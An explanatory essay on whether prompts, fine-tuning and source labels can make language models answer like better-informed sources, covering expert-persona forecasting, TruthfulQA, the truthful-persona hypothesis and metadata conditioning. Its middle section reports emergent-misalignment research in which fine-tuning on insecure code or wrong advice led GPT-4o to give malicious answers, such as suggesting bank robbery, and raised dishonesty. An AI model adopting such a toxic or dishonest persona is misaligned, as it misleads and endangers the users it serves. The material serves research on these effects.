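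The prompts changed the model's own forecasts. When Schoenegger and colleagues asked it directly, the superforecaster version was more accurate than the noisy version on all six questions. Its forecast of Mediterranean arrivals was 20% too high, while the noisy version's was 471% too high. Much of that advantage disappeared when people used the model's advice. The superforecaster group was more accurate on three questions and the noisy group on the other three. People may have ignored advice that looked absurd, or gained more from talking a question through than from the numbers.

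A question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, had a disproportionate effect on the results, and some participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. Without that question, average error was 0.40 with the superforecaster prompt and 0.47 with the noisy one (p = .024). The researchers chose this exclusion after seeing the data, so the difference is only a hypothesis for another experiment to test. The model's direct forecasts are better evidence, but mainly that a model can perform worse when told to, as the exam studies had already suggested.

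### When a role makes a model show its working

Role prompts once seemed to improve reasoning much more. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2024), Kong, Zhao and colleagues gave ChatGPT a role suited to each task, such as a mathematics teacher, before asking the questions. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on a set of algebra problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task that required joining the last letters of several words.

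Finding the last letter of a word takes no expertise, but writing out the words one at a time helps a model, because producing the whole answer at once leaves it no place to keep track of the letters. A gain this large on such a task suggests that the role made the model show its working. Kong and colleagues similarly describe role-play as a trigger for step-by-step reasoning, and a more effective one than asking for it directly. A simple explanation is that teachers usually show their steps, so a model predicting text in a teacher's voice will tend to write steps too. The steps improve the answer whether or not the model has simulated anything else about teachers.

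If that is how these prompts worked, they should do little for a model that reasons without being asked. The forecasting results fit this, since the prompts helped o1 and o1-mini no more than the other models. A direct test would hold the amount of reasoning fixed and vary only the role. If the role still improved the forecasts, that would be better evidence that the model was drawing on the simulated person's judgment.

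### What made forecasting bots better

AI forecasts have become much more accurate since these experiments. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval in which a team of the ten best bots competes with ten professional forecasters. A bot is a program that typically searches for news and then asks one or more language models for a probability. When an event happens, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities the bots and the professionals gave it. For example, if the bots gave the event 49% and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots would score about −20.

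Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots' average score rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The remaining gap between the bots and the professionals is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar change on ForecastBench, which supplied the questions for the prompt experiments.

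The persona used during much of this rise can't explain it. Metaculus enters its own bots to compare models, and since 2024 it has given them largely the same prompt, which opens, "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job." The prompt then tells the model to consider the time remaining, the status quo and a scenario for each outcome, and to give extra weight to the status quo. In the second quarter of 2025, the best bot with this prompt used o3 and came second among all the bots. Human professionals won by 20 points that season, so the persona evidently did not bring the model up to their level. By spring 2026, the bots as a group had nearly caught up with the professionals, but the best one with this prompt had slipped to 18th, behind others with more elaborate systems for research and forecasting.

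Changing the model while keeping the prompt fixed made a large difference. In late 2024, Metaculus ran four bots that differed only in their model. On a scale where 0 is the average bot, their scores ranged from −9.9 for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.6 for o1-preview. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.6. Some of these differences could be due to chance.

The people who build bots mostly credit better models and better research. Metaculus compared 33 features of the spring 2026 bots with their scores. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast correlated most strongly with score (0.42), followed by checking similar questions or prediction markets (0.34) and collecting information directly from web pages (0.33). Explicit use of base rates had almost no correlation (0.02). None of these correlations was significant after correcting for the number of features, and the survey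 did not ask about personas. In written advice collected by Metaculus, one bot maker reported starting with 13 named roles, including a proponent, an opponent and several domain analysts. Cutting these to two models made the system simpler and more predictable, and the bot maker said that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 had helped more than any prompt change. Others disagreed on some points. One called anchoring on base rates the biggest improvement, one blamed a newer model for overconfident forecasts, and another warned that a bad prompt could ruin a great model.

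Prompts may still help weaker models. In a 2025 experiment, Wilson used software to search for better forecasting prompts. The search produced a significant improvement for GPT-4.1-nano, a moderate one for the larger GPT-4.1, and none for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. We would expect this pattern if reasoning training already gives a model much of what a good prompt used to add.

The spring tournament also provides evidence, which the exam studies lacked, that the models could do better than they did by default. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher level of reasoning, and all eight scored better at the higher level. GPT-5.1 scored 4.56 at the standard level and 11.32 at the higher one with the same professional forecaster in the prompt, so naming a professional had not been enough to produce the better forecasts. Metaculus did not run the same bots without the opening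 sentence, so the persona may have contributed something, but most of the improvement that might have been expected from it came from letting the model think for longer.

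## Fine-tuning on true answers and the truthful persona

Most of the exam and forecasting experiments used assistant models, whose default answers may leave an expert prompt little to improve. A better place to look for improvement is questions that a model gets wrong by predicting human text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 such questions in 38 categories, including health, law and superstition, each of which some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely given the model's training text.

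In 2021, larger models did worse on these questions. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the smallest model gave true answers 44% of the time and the largest 27%. To check whether odd wording caused the errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words per question to make ordinary trivia. For example, GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when the question was changed to ask about mops, it answered that they can be used to clean floors. Larger models did better on the altered questions, so they could handle questions worded this way. They more likely erred on the originals because they had learned popular beliefs more thoroughly.

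### What the professor prompt changed

TruthfulQA counts an answer as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave true answers 94% of the time, and answers both true and informative 87% of the time.

TruthfulQA tested the largest GPT-3, a base model, with several prompts. One introduced a Professor Smith, who was told to read each question literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Another gave sample answers from a conspiracy theorist.

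| Text before the question | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theorist's answers | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary trivia with answers (default) | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| Nothing | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Start of a blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Chat between two users | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| Professor Smith's instructions and answers | 58.1% | 21.4% |

The professor prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, but almost all of the increase came from uninformative answers. With no prompt, GPT-3 gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative. The default prompt is also an unfairly weak baseline because, for more than half of the benchmark, Lin and colleagues discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly with it.

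Compared with no prompt, the professor prompt lowered the share of false answers by 29 percentage points and the share of true and informative answers by 2. Declining questions at random would have lowered the share of true and informative answers by about 8 points. GPT-3 must therefore have declined more often where it would have been wrong, or corrected some of its answers. Knowing when to decline is valuable in a judge, but the prompt asked GPT-3 to decline when unsure, and Lin and colleagues did not test the same instructions without the professor.

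### How a model could group truthful authors

Joshi and colleagues wanted to explain how a model trained on unlabeled text could learn to separate truth from falsehood. Their hypothesis starts with the sources of that text, which differ in beliefs and style. No source is right about everything, but sources that are usually right may resemble one another in style or in the facts they agree on. In their example, the BBC and the New York Times both report that COVID vaccines are safe, and both write formally.

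This resemblance is useful for predicting text, so a model learns to represent these sources as a group, which Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona. Given a question, the model infers from the context which group is likely to be answering and answers as that group would, even if the most common claim on the subject is false.

If this is right, a model's activations should indicate whether its answer will be true before it starts to answer. Training on a few true answers should also make it more truthful on unrelated subjects, because the training changes which group the model imitates.

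Joshi and colleagues looked for the early signal in Alpaca, a small open instruction-following model. They trained linear probes on its activations as it processed TruthfulQA questions to predict whether its eventual answers would be true. The answers were labeled true or false by GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues had trained to imitate human raters. The best probe had an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines how often a probe is right when it predicts a given outcome with the share of cases of that outcome it identifies, and random guessing would score about 50% here. The score rose as Alpaca processed more of the question. Probes also beat guessing in five of the six largest categories, so they were not just detecting the topic.

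The signal is modest, since the best probe was right about 70% of the time, while always predicting a false answer would be right about 61% of the time because about 61% of Alpaca's answers were false. The signal also may not come from a persona. A probe could learn to recognize questions that are likely to lead to a mistake, such as "Why is it dangerous to be an organ donor?", which assumes something false. Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest that the activations encode style or false assumptions in the question.

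### Training Alpaca on true and false answers

To test whether truthfulness carries over to new questions, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. The questions share few facts. Knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, doesn't help answer whether one cold day disproves global warming. They fine-tuned another copy of Alpaca on false answers to the same questions. As controls, they fine-tuned one copy on answers from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and another on answers from MS MARCO, a general question-answering collection. They also tested every copy on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BIG-bench, after removing any that resembled TruthfulQA's. The table shows the percentage of true answers, with 95% margins of error.

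| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human raters | BIG-bench misconceptions, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 ± 7.4 | 31.7 ± 7.1 | 54.2 ± 10.7 |
| True answers | 74.4 ± 6.6 | 58.0 ± 7.5 | 59.4 ± 10.5 |
| False answers | 9.8 ± 4.5 | 6.7 ± 3.8 | 30.7 ± 9.9 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 ± 6.5 | 15.2 ± 5.4 | 45.3 ± 10.7 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 ± 7.4 | 21.3 ± 6.2 | 49.2 ± 10.7 |

Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers greatly improved its results on TruthfulQA. The gain carried over to whole categories that Joshi and colleagues had left out of training, and a fifth of the data worked as well as four fifths. Training on so few unrelated facts can't have taught Alpaca the answers to the test questions. It must have changed which of the answers it could already produce Alpaca gave, or how it phrased them.

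Training Alpaca on TriviaQA made it less truthful, even though TriviaQA's answers are also true. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary trivia having no popular false answers, so a correct reply is weak evidence of which group is speaking. Alternatively, trivia may train a model to answer every question directly, when the right response to many TruthfulQA questions is to reject the premise.

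Human raters found a gain of 26 points, compared with 35 from GPT-judge. GPT-judge had learned from TruthfulQA's reference answers, and the fine-tuned Alpaca had learned to write similar ones, so GPT-judge may have favored a familiar style. Joshi and colleagues report truthfulness but not informativeness, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from safe non-answers like the professor's.

On the BIG-bench questions, training on true answers raised the score by only five points, or about four questions, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Training on false answers lowered the score much more, and that drop is unlikely to be chance. Outside TruthfulQA, the experiment clearly shows that training on false answers makes a model less truthful, but not that training on true answers makes it more truthful. There was a similar asymmetry when models were given expert and novice roles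 on exams. Alpaca was still wrong on 40% of the BIG-bench questions, so it had room to improve if it knew the answers.

### Surface cues in TruthfulQA

Answer style could explain why the gain was large on TruthfulQA and small elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA. A model that learns to start its answers with a denial would improve on every category, including those left out of training, without imitating anyone truthful.

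*Judging by the Cover* audits such cues. True answers in TruthfulQA tend to begin with a negation, contain hedges and run longer than false ones. Removing pairs to reduce these cues left 476 of the 790 pairs, though models ranked much the same on the smaller set (rank correlation 0.915). The audit also includes questions with the cues reversed, where the false answer is hedged and the true one is a bare assertion. Testing the fine-tuned Alpaca on questions like these would show whether it had learned more than the style of true answers.

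The multiple-choice version has a different problem, which is that simple rules can often pick the right option without using the question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, 2025) showed that such rules could in theory do this 79.6% of the time, and Turner's working version was right about two thirds of the time. One rule eliminates any option that implies another, since only one can be correct. For example, if Jesus turned water into wine, then water can be turned into wine, so the first claim can't be the only right answer. This doesn't affect the Alpaca results, because Alpaca wrote its own answers, but many papers report multiple-choice scores as a measure of truthfulness.

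In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar form and length. Nearly all models scored higher on this version than on the old one. That suggests they had not been relying on the shortcuts, since the old version's extra options would then have helped them.

The same post reports that the most capable models are now often the most truthful, which reverses the 2021 trend. Much like the persona hypothesis, the post divides the score into background knowledge and a "truthful orientation". Base models score well below assistant models that do equally well on standard tests of capability, so something in assistant training improves this orientation. This is better evidence that base models have room to improve than anything from the Alpaca experiment. But developers may train on questions like TruthfulQA's,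 and the gap doesn't show how far the improvement extends to other subjects. Strong assistants also have little room left to improve on the benchmark. By early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on the new version.

### Seven authors and four operators

In their invented arithmetic, Joshi and colleagues could control how much truthful authors resembled one another, which nobody can do with the web. This let them test whether a truthful persona depends on that resemblance. They trained small networks on equations, each labelled with its author, from A to G. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false one is subtraction, an author given 3 and 2 will write either 5 or 1.

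In the training data, authors A, B and C used all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only the first three. For those three, G nearly always used the true meaning, D nearly always used the false one, and E and F used a mix of the two. Joshi and colleagues then tested which meaning the network predicted D, E, F and G would each use for the fourth operator.

They ran the experiment with and without a group of reliable authors:

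- **With a truthful group:** A and B were reliable on all four operators, and C was unreliable on all of them. The network expected G to use the true meaning of the fourth operator and D the false one, with little variation across ten sets of operator definitions.
- **Without a truthful group:** A, B and C were each reliable on two operators, with little overlap. The network expected G to use the *false* meaning of the fourth operator, despite G's nearly perfect record. The author most similar to G among those it had fully observed used the false meaning there, and the network followed that author.

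A good record therefore carried over to a new subject only when similar authors had covered that subject and got it right. The network was selecting from the available authors rather than extrapolating beyond them. Even when it was wrong about G, the true meaning of the fourth operator was in its training data. Joshi and colleagues expect the mechanism to fail in contexts where the training data contain no true statements. A truthful persona of this kind would not help with tampering that no person understands.

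Their definition of truth leads to a similar limit, because they count text as truthful if it agrees with facts that most domain experts accept. TruthfulQA relies on sources such as Wikipedia. A model can get full marks on either benchmark by predicting what a well-read fact-checker would say, so neither can distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator that models a well-informed person.

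### Computing both answers

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the network computes only the answer it is about to give. Using the version with a truthful group, they trained one probe to read the true answer from the network's activations just before it replied, and another to read the false answer. On the fourth operator, the true-answer probe was right 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the author, and the false-answer probe was right 79% to 96% of the time. Control probes for the answers to unrelated operations reached at most 48% and 25%, respectively.

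The network evidently computed both answers, whichever author it was imitating. Joshi and colleagues conclude that it then picks the one that suits the persona. The probes can't confirm this, because finding both answers in the activations doesn't show how the network uses them. To show that, the experimenters would have to alter one of the stored answers and see whether the output changed.

If language models work this way, fine-tuning can make them more truthful just by changing which answer they pick. That would explain why Alpaca needed so few examples. But in the arithmetic, true and false answers were equally easy to compute. In real text, the truth can be harder to work out than the myth, and a model may have learned only the myth.

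Probes of full-sized models give some support to the idea of a shared representation of truth. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that truth probes worked better on new material when trained on more varied datasets. Probes can also be more accurate than a model's own outputs. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found that this advantage often came from better calibration on uncertain answers rather than from confident knowledge the model had failed to express.

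### False answers and changes of character

The clearest effect in Alpaca was the harm from false answers, and later work found a more dramatic version in larger models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on wrong advice in eight subjects, including mathematics and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice did not produce this effect.

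Wang and colleagues compared the models' activations before and after training, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into features people can try to interpret. Training on wrong answers had strengthened several features linked to bad characters. Adding one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. The effect also appeared in a reasoning model that was only rewarded for wrong answers and had none to copy. This suggests that training was selecting a character the model had already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this because it identifies the relevant part of the model before any misaligned training.

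These results support the claim that a narrow set of answers can change whom a model imitates on every subject. But the character imitated here differs from the misinformed author of the truthful persona hypothesis, who believes the false answers he gives, as a superstitious person does. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features to a million web documents and found stories about domination and villains, who may give false answers without believing them.

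Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested whether this difference matters. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on answers with five degrees of wrongness. For example, a mildly wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The less plausible the answers were to the model before training, the more misaligned it became. When the training errors were in mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after the mildest errors to over 60% after the worst. Wang and colleagues had found slightly more misalignment from subtle errors than from obvious ones. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because Wang's team did not count absurd replies as misaligned, and their models often gave such replies after training on obvious errors.

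After training, the Qwen models wrote false answers but still gave the true answer a higher probability when it appeared as a multiple-choice option. Their MMLU scores fell only slightly. This seems similar to the arithmetic network, which kept the true answer available while giving the false one. But a truth probe was worse at distinguishing false answers from the truth in the models' activations after training on more extreme errors.

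Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then taught the model one false fact at a time, in two ways. Some training data came from a model instructed to assert the fact and never admit it was false. Other data described a world in which the fact was true. The second method led the model to accept the fact more fully, and it produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Perhaps the model infers from the first kind of data that the speaker is a liar, because the speaker asserts something they know to be false. The researchers instead attribute the misalignment to an inconsistency between what the model states and what it represents as true, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right. They also used persona vectors, a 2025 method from Anthropic that measures a trait as a direction in a model's activations. Dishonesty was among the three traits that grew most in their main experiments,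 which is consistent with both explanations.

### Untruthfulness without malice

If one bad persona caused all of this, untruthfulness and malice should appear together. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA fell significantly in 13 of the 24 runs and broader alignment in 7, but only 5 runs showed both. Truthfulness also tended to fall as the model learned to write insecure code, while alignment usually fell later. Some runs may have just missed the threshold for significance on one of the tests, so the true overlap could be larger.

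*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for a Llama-3.3-70B model that became misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Its score on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Pushing its activations in a direction associated with honesty raised the score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of its answers to other questions were still misaligned, down from 40.7%. Because 79.4% is well above the original score, the original model evidently had room to be more honest. But the gain doesn't show that the model's beliefs became more accurate, since MASK measures whether a model says what it believes.

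Researchers have studied good characters less. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on wrong advice also weakens a feature tied to the ordinary assistant character. Restoring that feature reduced misalignment to below 1%. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless examples to repair a model trained on insecure code. Both methods returned a model to its usual behavior, but neither experiment tested whether the model could become more accurate than it was originally.

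The belief results also complicate the use of human judgments as training data. When a human label is wrong and the model has the right answer, training on the label teaches the model to state something it represents as false. A correct label can do the same if the model is confidently wrong. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues note that a model can't distinguish a correction that contradicts its prior knowledge from a falsehood. Their true training answers were ones the model already tended to favor, so they did not test whether training on true answers the model represents as false would make it more or less truthful.

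## Web addresses as labels of source quality in pretraining

The test of the truthful-persona hypothesis used invented arithmetic in which a letter identified each equation's author. Developers can label real text in a similar way, because most documents in web training data have a known address, though developers usually discard it. Keeping the address during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, tests whether conditioning works better when each training document is labeled with its source.

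In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain the expected benefit of labels using a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, a few chatty sentences can lead the model to predict Reddit text. With the site's name in front, the model doesn't have to infer the source, because the label fixes how much weight it gives each kind of author.

### Training with addresses and then without them

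Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The model had to predict the document but not the address. For the last 10% they left the addresses out, so that the model would also work without one. They needed this stage because a model that saw addresses throughout training averaged 50.3% on their tests when the prompt had no address, against 55.7% for a model with ordinary training.

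The main comparison used models with 1.6 billion parameters, each trained on 160 billion tokens of the same filtered web text. Gao and colleagues tested them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and several tests of science and common sense, with five worked examples before each question. With no address in the prompt, the label-trained model averaged 56.7%, one percentage point above the ordinary model and equal to an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

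Because the prompts named no source, this gain shows that labels help a model learn, not that it can simulate a better source. The gain was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 points for models with 3 and 8 billion. Labels did not reliably make models more truthful. The TruthfulQA score was 3.3 points higher with label training at 1.6 billion parameters, 1.7 points lower at 3 billion, and about the same at 8 billion.

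### Asking for a better website

To test simulation, Gao and colleagues put an address suited to each benchmark in front of its questions.

| Model (1.6 billion parameters) | No address | Suitable address | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.7% | 55.8% | +0.1 |
| Training with addresses | 56.7% | 57.2% | +0.5 |

Gao and colleagues made up the addresses, using www.factquizmaster.com for a test of science facts and www.factcheckfun.com for TruthfulQA. An invented address can work because a model processes an address as pieces of text. If pages from sites with "fact" or "quiz" in their names tended to contain questions with correct answers, the model can predict the same for a new site with such a name. Gao and colleagues chose each address without trying alternatives, so the gain does not come from testing several and reporting the best.

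Half a point is still very little, and it comes from one label-trained model. To estimate the noise, Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of the ordinary model's training on three different sets of text, and the averages ranged from 55.5% to 55.7%. That makes the one-point gain from label training look real, although the three runs shared 90% of their training and so differ less than separate runs would. These repeats don't show whether a second label-trained model would respond to the addresses in the same way.

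The results on individual benchmarks give another reason for doubt. If the addresses made the label-trained model imitate more reliable sources, its TruthfulQA score should rise more than the ordinary model's. But the address raised the label-trained model's score by 1.6 points and the ordinary model's by 1.9. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the label-trained model gained 1.4 points and the ordinary model 1.3. The label-trained model's larger average gain therefore came from other benchmarks.

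Addresses had a bigger effect when the prompt contained no worked examples. The next table shows the label-trained model's scores with the address of either Fact Monster, a trivia site, or 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts.

| Address in the prompt | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 48.4% | 69.6% | 43.2% |
| boards.4chan.org | 53.6% | 47.8% | 66.7% | 41.1% |
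| www.factmonster.com | 60.9% | 52.4% | 70.7% | 45.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the address of the better source, Fact Monster, added 6.2 points and that of the worse one, 4chan, took away 1.1, the reverse of the usual pattern with expert and novice roles. The model clearly had room to improve, because five worked examples with no address raised its score to 63.8%. But worked examples mostly indicate that the task is a quiz and how the answers should look, rather than adding knowledge, and a trivia site's address can convey much the same thing. Fact Monster and 4chan also differ in subject and format, so the 7.3-point gap between them can't be attributed to reliability alone. Gao and colleagues report no scores for the ordinary model with these two addresses, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on label training.

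### Labels with no meaning

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, always the same one for the same site. The model again averaged 56.7% without a label in the prompt. Short topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", did almost as well (56.6%), but keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", did worse (56.2%). Labels therefore seem to help learning mainly by grouping related documents. The random strings don't explain why invented addresses work, since a model trained on random strings couldn't interpret a new one, so an unfamiliar address can steer a model only if its words mean something.

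A meaningless label could still indicate reliability, because pages from one site tend to be about equally reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in isolation in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about who each alias referred to, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random tags. The answers always agreed with statements that had the first tag and contradicted those that had the second.

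The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, with the same tags but no questions. Its answers later reflected the new statements more often when they carried the reliable tag. Subject and format were the same under both tags, so the difference must have come from the tags' track records. The effect was small. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, statements under a tag the model had never seen did even better than those under the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. The experiment also measures which statements a model absorbs in training, not whether it can answer as a reliable source would.

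### Quality scores as labels

A more direct approach is to label each document with its quality. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested this by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. A model trained with full web addresses as labels needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training. Labels giving a document's educational-value score, topic or format made no difference. Fan and colleagues also could not reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' recipe, possibly because they used different data, models and testing software.

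*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025) found that the quality labels had been too coarse, because rounding and filtering had left only three levels. The same scores did help when put on a scale from 25 to 50. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks. Each figure above 47% is an average over three training runs.

| Label during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
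| None | 46.7% |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality, fine scale | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 categories | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same for every document | 47.1% |

Finer labels helped as much for topic and format as for quality, which again suggests that grouping matters more than quality. The last row is harder to explain by quality, because five tokens that carried no information about any document produced two thirds of the gain from fine quality scores. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens differed between good and bad documents, so the model may have learned to track quality on its own.

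The prompts in these tests left the label empty, so the table doesn't show the effect of asking for high quality. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* also tested this. Adding "Quality Score: 5" to the prompt raised the average of the model trained on quality scores from 46.6% to 47.0%. Adding suitable topic and format labels raised the average of the model trained on those labels from 46.7% to 47.5%, so describing the kind of page helped more than asking for a good one. On CommonsenseQA, asking for quality added 3.3 points, but the resulting 44.3% was still below the 45.1% that the ordinary model scored without a label.

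Requests for quality worked much better in *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the chip company NVIDIA. The researchers had a language model rate documents for expertise, accuracy, educational value and style, then put a label from "low" to "high" before each one. In a model with 7.5 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy from 43.1% to 48.7%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.8% to 50.2%. The ordinary model had the same labels available at test time, so the prompt alone can't explain the gain. In related runs on mathematics and code, label-trained models did about as well as ordinary ones when the prompt had no label, so the benefit there came from asking for quality. This makes the study the best evidence that a model can use a learned quality label to answer better.

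Two things complicate the use of these quality labels as evidence about better judges. In the run with the figures above, only documents from the mathematics and code collections carried labels, so any label also indicated that the document was mathematics or code. And "high" meant that another language model had rated the document highly, so a model that learns this label learns to predict that judge's ratings, including its mistakes. A web address avoids this second problem because it records a document's source rather than a judgment of its quality.

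### When labels hurt

Labels can also make a model worse at inferring who is writing. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2025) generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five two-way choices. Labels on half of the training strings revealed one, three or all five choices. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabeled string and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically.

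| Choices revealed in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 given | First 25 given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

Models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely on the shortest prompts. The model trained with three choices revealed outperformed the one trained without labels on 10-symbol prompts, but the model trained with all five revealed was behind at 10 symbols and slightly ahead at 25. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting prediction into two steps, inferring the label from the text and then continuing the text given the label. Training with labels makes the second step easier to learn but gives the model less practice at the first. A long prompt makes up for this because it contains enough clues to identify the grammar.

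The web experiments show a milder version of this problem. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with web addresses beat the one trained without them by 1.1 points when the prompt included five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points when it included none. Labeled pretraining may help little or even hurt when people ask short questions without naming a source, as they often do. Supplying the right label at test time avoids the problem.

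### What label training adds to a prompt

Testing whether labels in training make labels in prompts more effective requires giving the same labeled prompts to models trained with and without labels. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) did this in *MAPLE*, using news articles labeled by web address, country and continent. They asked 1,700 questions whose answers differ by country, such as which agency publishes the census, and counted how often a model shifted to the locally correct answer when the country in the prompt changed.

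| Model size | Ordinary training | Training with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Labels in training helped models of both sizes, but tripling the model's size helped far more. Larger models evidently learn from ordinary text how to use much of the information such a label conveys. The result is also about location rather than reliability, since every answer is correct somewhere.

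Models respond to the apparent reliability of a source named in a prompt, but not robustly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting claims from different sources. The models favored governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. Castillo and colleagues try to make labels harder to override by feeding them to the model through a separate input that the text can't alter. Their 3-billion-parameter model kept following its labels under adversarial prompts that defeated other steering methods. However, those labels describe the content of the coming text, not the reliability of its author.

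Source labels have also been used to train larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model that uses 11 billion parameters at a time, describes putting content type, language, domain and source before each training example. The labels were meant to make learning more efficient, which is also the benefit of web addresses with the strongest evidence.

A clean test of reliability would need sources that match in subject and format but differ in how often they are right, such as two trivia sites with the same questions, one of which has more wrong answers. Such pairs of websites are rare. Chess records come closer because they all have the same format and include a measure of each player's skill.

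## Chess models told how strong the player is

Chess has two measures of skill that ordinary text lacks. Regular players on Lichess, a free site that publishes its games, have ratings based on their results, and a chess engine, a program that plays much better than any human, can score each move. Researchers can therefore ask a model to play like someone of a given strength and check whether it did, without relying on anyone's impression of expertise.

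Most rating systems build on one devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, in which the difference between two ratings predicts a player's average score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76%, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%. Ratings run from about 500 for beginners to about 3000 for the strongest professionals. They depend on the pool of players, so 2500 on Lichess and 2500 in tournament chess represent different levels of skill.

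### Giving a model a rating

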